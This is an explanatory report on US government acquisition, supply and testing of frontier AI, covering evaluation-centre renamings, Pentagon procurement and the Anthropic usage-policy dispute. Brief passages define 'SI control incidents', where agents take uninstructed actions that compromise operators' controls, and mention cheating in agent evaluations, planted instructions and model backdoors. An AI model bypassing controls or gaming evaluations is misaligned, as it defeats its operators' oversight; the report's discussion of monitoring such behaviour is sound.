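# How the state acquires, supplies and tests frontier AI: defence adoption, federal research data and government evaluation

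## The agencies, the terms and how the state's role grew

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Private companies build nearly all of them. The United States government is involved with these systems in four ways. It buys them for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and civilian offices. It supplies their makers with things that are hard to get elsewhere, chiefly scientific data and time on very large computers. A small centre in the Commerce Department tests models for dangerous abilities, with help from the security agencies. The White House writes rules, which so far bind federal agencies much more tightly than they bind the companies.

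The state is a customer, supplier, evaluator and rule-maker for frontier AI, and each role gives it different interests. A department that wants a model running on its network by spring has a reason to rush the testing. An agency that shares data and computers with a company is that company's partner, which makes it awkward for the agency to evaluate the company's models as well. Other governments have the same roles but divide them differently, though most of the work takes place in the United States.

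### Models, agents and networks

A language model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with billions, and in the biggest cases probably trillions, of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer runs text, code and images through the network, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next prediction more accurate. The final numbers are the model's *weights*. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing if a rival releases a better one.

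Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can run or retrain it without asking the developer. Most American frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access instead. The customer sends a request to the company's computers and gets an answer. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A government agency that rents access depends on the company's servers and terms, and an evaluator who tests the model over the same connection sees its inputs and outputs but little of what happens in between. An evaluator who has the weights can also study the model's internals, or train away its refusals to see how it behaves without them.

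An *AI agent* is a model running in a loop, with a goal and tools such as a web browser and a command line. The model proposes an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. A person may notice a chatbot's error before acting on it, but an agent that errs has already acted. Federal agencies now call the worst cases "SI control incidents" (SI is "super intelligence", the official federal name for AI since September 2026). *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, defines such an incident as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The computer system is the source of the incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The definition excludes actions that an outsider tricked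 the agent into taking with a planted instruction, because the agencies count those as instructed.

*Safeguards* are the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep a released model from giving harmful help. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to decline certain requests. Others operate outside the model. A second model may screen questions and answers, and staff may review suspicious accounts. A usage policy, by contrast, is a contract term that forbids a use but does not physically prevent it. A supplier can waive the policy and leave the refusals in place, or remove the refusals and keep the policy, so it matters which of the two a government customer is asking about.

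*Unclassified* networks carry ordinary government business, including sensitive material that isn't secret, and can connect to the internet. *Secret* networks hold information whose disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and *top-secret* networks hold information whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage. The Pentagon's main secret network is SIPRNet, and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. Security rules keep both apart from the public internet, so their users cannot call a model in a company's commercial data centre. Somebody must install a copy on approved machines inside the network, and people with clearances must maintain it. The developer then usually can no longer see how people use the model, so any monitoring it did from outside falls to the government, which may not do it.

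### Who holds which role

The table gives the main role of each of the seven bodies that recur in this report. "The Pentagon" refers to the Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025.

| Body | Where it sits | Main role | Its business with frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | The Pentagon | Customer | Brings AI models into military use |
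| National Security Agency (NSA) | The Pentagon and the intelligence community | Evaluator | Assesses cyber capability in classified settings |
| Department of Energy and its national laboratories | Cabinet department | Supplier | Provides supercomputers, research data and scientists |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Commerce Department | Evaluator | Runs unclassified tests and drafts voluntary standards |
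| General Services Administration (GSA) | Independent agency | Customer | Buys for civilian agencies and runs USAi, a shared platform for AI models |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | White House | Rule-maker | Coordinates federal cybersecurity policy |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | White House | Rule-maker | Drafts AI policy for the President |

Most of the agencies have more than one role. The NSA both uses and evaluates AI, and under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 its director decides which models are dangerous enough in cyber operations to need special handling. The Energy Department's scientists also use AI, while the department's role as a supplier depends on the Genesis Mission. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the mission as a single research system made up of the laboratories' people, computers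 and data.

NIST has the most mixed role. It is a standards body that usually produces measurement methods, which industry may adopt or ignore. In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would join the Genesis Mission through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. Its evaluation centre also has an agreement with the GSA that, according to NIST, will support evaluation when the government buys models for USAi. Under this agreement the evaluator works directly for the customer. Catching a bad product probably costs least at the time of purchase, but testing then also ties the evaluator to the customer's purchasing schedule.

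NIST has no power to make rules that bind developers. Its web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes both the agreements with developers and the standards as voluntary. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports remarks from May 2025 in which Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that people want to know whether someone has checked a model, and said "we're not going to regulate it". Binding instructions come from the President's executive orders, which are addressed to agencies.

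### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The evaluation centre has had three names in about three years. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST in 2023–24, under President Joe Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new body, as the Associated Press recalls in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and this sharing is still voluntary.

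Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. The institute survived, though its future was somewhat uncertain. It did not take part in the Paris AI summit early that year. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a new name that kept the word "safety". A draft press release left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Within days Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

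Accounts differ on how much changed besides the name. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as the old core mission under a new name. SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, reported that the Commerce Department had also adjusted the centre's priorities. The two readings are more compatible than they first appear, because the daily work continued while the stated purpose changed. CAISI stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers and staff, and it went on making voluntary agreements with developers, testing models and working with the defence and intelligence agencies. But it was now to be industry's primary point of contact in the government, and its international work acquired a commercial and diplomatic aim, to guard American technology against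 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and to secure American dominance of international standards. A centre can test a model for help with bioweapons equally well under either charter, but the new purpose may affect what it does with an unwelcome result.

The next document with lasting effects was the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In an order of 23 January, which CounselStack reproduces, Trump gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write it. The plan lists recommendations to agencies, and NIST has been working through its share. One of those concerned the large group of outside organisations that advises the centre on measurement.

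That group began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. (ExecutiveGov dates it to 2023 and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* to 2024, probably because NIST invited members in 2023 and launched the group in 2024.) It started with about 200 partners and reached about 280. FedScoop points out that NIST published no record of meetings, goals or results, so it is hard to establish what the partners did. In 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, reopened membership on a first-come, first-served basis, and gave it wider aims that include the adoption of American AI. Here too, NIST dropped "safety" from the name but kept part of the safety work. Of the six task groups, one deals with chemical and biological security and another with risks and impacts. The others cover subjects such as test standards, evaluation methods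 and templates for documenting datasets and models.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service report, lists among the order's tasks a voluntary framework under which companies would disclose models to the government. A group that included the Treasury, the NSA, NIST and the Pentagon was to produce the framework by 1 August. The report also finds that some of the tasks resemble those in Biden's rescinded order. By then, testing was as much a job for the security agencies as for a standards institute.

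### "Super intelligence" and the third name

Trump's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, requires agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. On 22 September he had told the United Nations General Assembly that the country should drop the term "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, from MeriTalk, reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, used the new term at the Security Council a day after that speech.

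The order changed very little in law. Its text, which Hindustan Times reprinted in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines "super intelligence" exactly as federal statute already defines "artificial intelligence". The definition covers more or less any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. Outside government the phrase usually means something more. *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, written by Samuel Hammond for the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reserves it for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects. A spam filter therefore counts as super intelligence under the government's definition but not under Hammond's. But the order did give the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a definition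 for Congress that reflects the newer systems' abilities.

Agencies need not revise older regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants, so both vocabularies will be in use for years. CAISSI's page uses both. The mission text uses "SI" throughout, but below it are a research post on cheating in "AI agent evaluations" and a "CAISI" assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from June. The page also lists the "Department of Defense" among the centre's partners, a year after the government began using "Department of War".

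The evaluation centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in the same weeks of autumn 2026. The exact day is uncertain, but the centre was using the name by 16 October, when it published guidance on control incidents with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for public comment dated 24 November, also uses it. NIST's general topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September, the day after the order.

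This time the mission barely changed. NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI" in the 2025 wording and now refers to "NIST staff" instead of the Information Technology Laboratory, the part of NIST with which the centre was supposed to develop standards. (NIST may have made the second edit before the renaming.) The centre still leads unclassified evaluations and concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also still assesses foreign systems, including whether they might contain backdoors.

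Other names changed along with it. The NSA has a Super Intelligence Security Center, and the consortium has become the NIST SI Consortium. Members of the consortium's Task Group 8, which covers agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, commented on the October guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST therefore appears to have added task groups to the original six, at least one of them because of agents.

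On the day of the vocabulary order, heads of large technology companies signed a pledge with Trump to keep internal controls on their models and bring in outside auditors. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that the pledge set no penalties and apparently let companies choose their own evaluators. Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the formation of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal effort and the government's dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. The Hindustan Times's *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the force answers to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

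Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became Trump's AI "czar" and one of the Force's four leaders. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Intelligence and defence, two of the government's main customers for frontier models, are therefore represented among the leaders. Commerce, which houses the civilian evaluator, and Energy, which houses the main supplier, are not. However, the Associated Press reported that by November CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

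## Buying frontier models for defence and intelligence

The US Department of Defense adopts a frontier model in six steps. An office states a need, and a contracting officer chooses a type of contract. A security official then accepts the risk of running the system, engineers install it on a network of the right classification, and other staff connect it to the department's data. The last step is to replace the model when a newer version appears, which can happen every few months. The steps often overlap or run out of order. In July 2025, for instance, the department signed agreements with four developers partly to find out what their models could do.

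### Stating the need

Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) distinguishes agency-directed buying, in which an office writes a requirement and looks for a product to meet it, from vendor-driven buying, which starts with a supplier's offer, such as a new AI feature in software the agency already has. Vendor-driven buying saves time, but the agency doesn't have to write down what the tool should improve, so it is harder to tell later whether the tool worked.

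Much of the Pentagon's current demand for frontier models comes from its leadership. In an AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a demonstration within six months (Department of War, 2026). One, GenAI.mil, is to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models at every classification level. Others cover AI agents for battle management, combat simulation, and turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

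Under the memorandum, suppliers must also be able to deliver their latest models to the department within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. "Model objectivity" is another primary criterion, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had 90 days to write benchmarks for it. Contracts must also allow any lawful use, the condition at the centre of the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that this was the third such strategy in about four years and identifies the 30-day deadline as a sharp break with past practice.

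Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum applies this reasoning both to tools that draft travel forms, where it may be right, and to tools that help choose targets, where it may be wrong. A supplier could also meet the deadline with a model that is poor at the job. The strategy calls for measures of "mission impact", but it makes these and usage figures together the main basis for future funding. Every programme therefore has a reason to report high usage, which is much easier to produce than mission impact.

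The department also has to decide whether to buy a commercial model or pay for one adapted to military work. Before GenAI.mil it relied largely on what James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary for research, called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Few government laboratories can spend as much as a commercial developer, and models built in-house quickly fall behind. But Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than purpose-built military ones. Her argument is worth taking seriously partly because commercial training data includes a lot of public web text, which an adversary can tamper with. The Pentagon has mostly compromised by buying commercial products with government hosting and a selected set of features,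 such as Gemini for Government, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government.

### Contract types and ceilings

An ordinary federal purchase follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook on competition, pricing, accounting and rights in data. An *"other transaction" agreement* is a contract, but the law doesn't class it as a procurement contract, so most of the rulebook doesn't apply. Congress lets the Pentagon use these agreements for research, prototypes and follow-on production. The two sides negotiate terms that the regulation would otherwise settle, including who owns the results and what the government may audit. The Pentagon can move to production without a new competition if it held one for the prototype and the prototype succeeded.

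This suits AI companies that have never kept their accounts the way defence contractors must, and buyers who cannot yet describe the finished product. But someone has to negotiate the protections that a standard contract would include automatically. Oversight can also be lighter, because some experimental and research contracts may not require testing or a risk assessment.

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The awards were for prototypes, including workflows for AI agents. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, reports that they run for two years. At least Anthropic's and OpenAI's awards were other transaction agreements.

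A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement without changing it. The government commits money as it orders work, and it can stop well short of the ceiling. CDO Magazine's *DOD CDAO Partners with AI Firms to Tackle National Security Risks* (2025) mistakenly reported that the department was providing each company with $200 million. The Pentagon's contract notice for OpenAI, published a month before the joint announcement, valued the agreement at $200 million, with just under $2 million committed at signing. The four ceilings total $800 million, but the announcements don't state how much the department has since paid. Anthropic's ceiling was as high as the others', and within eight months the department had ordered its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems.

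Government offices can also buy frontier models without a prototype agreement. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that xAI's products became available for government purchase at the same time as its prototype award. Agencies often buy AI as a service, according to Biometric Update's account of the GAO study, so they have no copy of the model when the subscription ends.

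### Authorisation and network levels

Before a system may run on a government network, a designated official must sign an *authorisation to operate*. The official reads security evidence on what the system connects to, which controls protect it and which weaknesses remain, then formally accepts the remaining risk. The authorisation covers a particular system in a particular setting. Because the decision is about security, a model that regularly gives wrong answers can still qualify.

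The Pentagon uses the Defense Information Systems Agency's scale of *impact levels* for cloud services. Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the highest level for sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 is for secret data. Breaking Defense (2026) calls IL7 a "semi-official" term for networks above secret. Each higher level has fewer approved data centres and fewer people with the clearances to maintain the software.

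ChatGPT's progress to IL5 shows how long this can take. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February. By mid-June the company expected to start in "early July", according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). The product went live on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing. That was 203 days after the announcement, and on an unclassified network. The delay isn't quite comparable with the 30-day target, because the target runs from a model's public release and a new supplier takes longer to admit than an update from an existing one. But it suggests that the department can meet the target only if it authorises a supplier's whole delivery process once and then gives each new version a short check.

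Hegseth's strategy partly follows that approach. It lists authorisations among the "blockers" to remove and calls for quick reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's authorisation and skips its own review. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Reciprocity saves a lot of duplicated work, but a mistake in the original review carries over to every network that relies on it.

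Choosing between a shared government cloud and an isolated system mostly means weighing faster updates against greater isolation. On a shared cloud, the supplier updates one installation for many customers. On an isolated system, every new version is a separate installation. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret cloud, which is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks, according to Forecast International. By then OpenAI had newer models on general sale. But an isolated copy is much harder to attack from outside, and the supplier can't switch it off remotely. Security rules dictate the choice for secret and top-secret data, so buyers have a choice with sensitive unclassified work, for which the Pentagon has generally used the shared cloud.

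### GenAI.mil and its user numbers

GenAI.mil is a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models approved for sensitive unclassified work. The department opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as the only model and said that Claude (Anthropic's model), ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the dispute with Anthropic prevented the department from adding Claude as planned. ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file handling, projects and "custom GPTs" (versions of the chatbot with saved instructions). The Pentagon intends it for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

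Officials have often published user numbers for GenAI.mil, and most of these figures count everyone who has ever used the site. DefenseScoop reported 1.1 million unique users in early February 2026. The War Department's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* put the number at over 1.3 million at the start of May, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million on 2 July. On 22 September Mazol told a conference that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) also reports Mazol's estimate that about 500,000 of them seemed to use generative AI almost every day.

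A day later Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said that up to 2 million people a week were using the platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a slightly higher number. Stanley's figure conflicts with Mazol's total, because a weekly count can't exceed the number of people who have ever logged in. Mazol's total was probably out of date, since it had grown by about 600,000 between February and July and then did not change for nearly three months. Stanley may also have counted visits, or people outside the 3 million. The half-million estimate is more useful than either figure because it is at least an attempt to separate habitual users from people who tried the site once.

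The starting point is disputed too. Mazol and Stanley both compare the present numbers with the roughly 80,000 people in the department who used generative AI before GenAI.mil. But the Special Operations Association of America's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* puts the users of a single earlier chatbot, NIPRGPT, at about 700,000. Perhaps 80,000 was the number of regular users and 700,000 the number who had ever tried it. If so, the officials have been comparing earlier regular users with everyone who has ever logged in to GenAI.mil, which exaggerates the growth. A defence official also told DefenseScoop that NIPRGPT could do more than the early tools on GenAI.mil, so for some users the new platform was initially a downgrade. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* confuses the starting point further by giving 80,000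 as the number of people using GenAI.mil at its launch, whereas Mazol and Stanley meant everyone in the department who used generative AI before the platform existed.

Most of the work is administrative, such as drafting job descriptions, but some is more consequential. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials who were pleased to have AI write reports that help lawmakers supervise the department. Staff have also built agents on the platform. An official put the number at 100,000 in late April, and a week later the department put it at "hundreds of thousands" in a press release. Neither figure distinguishes agents in regular use from abandoned ones.

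### Classified networks and the intelligence agencies

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put frontier AI on its classified networks at IL6 and IL7. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were on contract and others were still settling the details. Officials did not disclose the contract values, the timetable or which models would come first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reports that the department already used OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools in military scenarios and that the agreements extended them to everyday operations.

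Nearly five months later, Mazol still said the department was "going to" spread frontier models to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes, the compartments with the tightest controls. Some classified users clearly have frontier models today, but a general classified service like the unclassified GenAI.mil was apparently still a plan in September.

The NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, belong to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, so the Pentagon's arrangements cover some intelligence agencies. The CIA buys separately. Public documents give only an outline of how intelligence agencies are adopting AI. The January strategy includes two intelligence projects and has a classified annex. It also requires the undersecretary for intelligence to open intelligence data to AI on the same schedule as other military data.

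Independent evaluations exist, but outsiders can't read them. The Pentagon's inspector general, the DoD OIG, lists a classified joint evaluation, dated 10 February 2026, of how the NGA integrated Maven, the military's system for combining sensor data and identifying targets. The government publishes the total intelligence budget but not the detail that would show spending on models. It also keeps secret which models each agency runs, what analysts ask them and how often the answers turn out wrong. Official statements that AI has improved intelligence work may be true, but outsiders can't check them.

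### Connecting a model to data

A model needs access to the department's records to answer questions such as which spare parts are running low. The January strategy gave each part of the department 30 days to deliver a catalogue of its data and systems to the CDAO. It also authorised the CDAO to order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refuses must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days.

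One of the simpler connections was to GAMECHANGER, a search tool for the department's policies. In June 2026 the CDAO (2026) began moving its contents into GenAI.mil so that staff could ask a chatbot about the policies. Much of the other data is harder to connect because offices record the same thing in different ways. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) describes work on 800 data sources across the department. At the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles military supplies, this work includes linking record systems and standardising the practices that made the records inconsistent.

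Classification is another obstacle. If a clerk has marked an ordinary maintenance log secret, a model on an unclassified network can't use it. Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary, complained in a memorandum of 5 October that outdated procedures lead to wrong classifications and trap data in separate systems. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that he ordered a trial of AI tools to help classify and declassify documents.

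A model that is well connected to data poses a different danger. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the software company Broadcom, described a hypothetical case in which a model has access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. A user asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer is in effect a list of military weaknesses that appears in no single source document. Lee sells security products, as MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* makes clear, but his point is sound. Security officers have long known that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined, and a model can combine them in seconds for anyone with a login.

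### Replacing a model, and depending on a supplier

Frontier models become outdated quickly, and the January strategy memorandum says the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". It also requires modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for an outside company to connect a replacement without the main contractor's help. A new version may still respond differently to the same instructions, so each replacement means rechecking the tasks and agents that people built on the old one, and the 30-day timeline will probably leave little time for this.

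Limited computing capacity also conflicts with the deadline. Stanley, whose office must enforce it, said in September that the shortage of computing power scared him and that the department needed models of "the right size and scope" for each use. The newest model is often expensive to run and isn't necessary for filling in a travel form. A buyer who took Stanley's advice would keep a small, older model for routine work and pay for the latest one only where the difference matters.

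Dependence on one supplier is hard to see while the relationship is good. The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic became visible in 2026, when the department designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. Anthropic's model, Claude, was built into other companies' software, so a list of direct contracts would not have shown everywhere the department used it. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, had to remove Claude from the platforms it runs for the department. GenAI.mil, the department's main AI service, had only Google's Gemini for almost nine months, so a dispute with Google in that period would have left more than a million people without the service.

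The department says it is building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Having several suppliers makes lock-in easier to avoid but doesn't guarantee it. The eight companies in the May agreements can't all replace one another, because Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly run clouds and Nvidia mainly makes chips. The CDAO started the GAMECHANGER connection with Google's Gemini Enterprise, and staff would have to rebuild any custom GPT, which is an OpenAI format, to use it with another supplier. The department could test its dependence on a supplier by switching off that supplier's services for a day and counting the tasks that stop.

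More suppliers also cost more. Each needs its own authorisation, testing and data connections, and users must learn which one to trust for what. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests that staff can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing answers helps to catch some errors, but the three models were trained on much of the same public text and can share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts. On balance, two or three suppliers that staff can switch between in practice look better than one or eight, at least for work that can't stop.

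### Civilian purchasing through OneGov and USAi

Civilian agencies buy smaller quantities, and many lack the specialists to negotiate with an AI company. The General Services Administration (GSA) tries to solve this through OneGov, negotiating a single price for the whole government. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply their chatbots for $1 for a year, and Google soon offered Gemini for 47 cents an agency. The same month GSA opened USAi, where agencies can try several companies' models in one place before they choose.

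A $1 subscription understates what the government will eventually pay, unlike a $200 million Pentagon ceiling, which overstates what it has spent. The agency pays the same for staff training, security reviews and data connections whatever the licence costs, and by the time the offer ends, its habits make leaving the supplier expensive. USAi's side-by-side trials help somewhat, because an agency that has tested an alternative is in a better position to bargain.

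### What auditors have found

Adoption counts show how many people opened a tool, but not whether it saved money or improved decisions. The Pentagon's evidence on both comes mostly from the people who built the tools. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads its GenAI Task Force, said that one agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15 and another cut the time for a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both savings are plausible, but an auditor would also want to know how much time people spent checking the output and how many errors they missed.

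For its April 2026 study, GAO analysed 44 AI contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. It found that agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, FedScoop reported. GSA manages an online repository for such lessons, but agencies were not yet contributing to it, according to Legis1, a policy news service. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation that they require officials to collect these lessons. GAO did not put a figure on waste, but waste is likely because one office can pay to discover a problem that another has already solved.

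GAO's October report examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Officials on four said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figure is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on officials' opinions of their own projects.

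The clearest finding about generative chat tools comes from a civilian department, Veterans Affairs. FedScoop reported that its inspector general found the department had given clinical staff such tools without proper oversight, which created risks for patients and limited the department's ability to monitor errors. The study ran from October 2025 to February 2026, when the tools were already in use.

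Spending records cannot replace this kind of audit. Brookings, a think tank, counted 489 new federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description between January 2022 and September 2023, and 1,743 between September 2023 and March 2026. The monthly rate more than doubled. Some of the rise may come from suppliers learning to put "AI" in the description, and a search for those words misses models bought as part of larger software contracts.

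## Setting the terms of military use

A government that buys access to a model also has to agree with the supplier on how it may use the model. The law overrides any contract that conflicts with it, so a contract can't permit a use that the Constitution or a statute forbids. A contract can rule out lawful uses, because a supplier doesn't have to sell every lawful use of its product. The supplier's usage policy binds a government customer only if a contract incorporates it, and if the two conflict, the contract usually prevails.

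The military often buys through an intermediary, which complicates this order. The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon on their own platforms had agreed to Anthropic's policy, so its limits applied to soldiers and analysts who had never negotiated them. If a government office breaks such a limit, the supplier can protest, sue or stop supplying, but it will probably never find out about a breach on a classified network.

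### The any-lawful-use clause

Hegseth meant his strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 to end these limits. The Department of War said it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave his undersecretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language "into any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". Defense One (2026) took this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general.

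An any-lawful-use clause removes the supplier's contractual grounds for objecting and leaves the department's own lawyers to decide what is lawful, at least until a court or Congress intervenes. It does not change what the law allows or remove the model's trained refusals.

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed something similar for civilian agencies on 6 March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to insert a new clause in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. The supplier would have granted "an irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license to use the AI System" for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) quotes the licence wording and expresses "grave concerns". The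 law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *AI for Government* (2026) that the clause would override a seller's commercial terms, so a usage policy would have had no effect where it conflicted with the clause.

In June, GSA issued a revised clause that covers large language models and mostly concerns protecting government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the revision as pulling back from the sweeping licence. It also adds supplier protections, such as written notice and a chance to fix a fault before the government ends a contract for cause. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) summarised it for contractors in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

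National-security buyers took the opposite approach in the same month. Under a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. By then the Pentagon had spent four months trying to exclude one such company.

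### How the dispute with Anthropic began

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It treats most of the facts as undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

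The department evidently did not see these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a prototype agreement with the company in July 2025.

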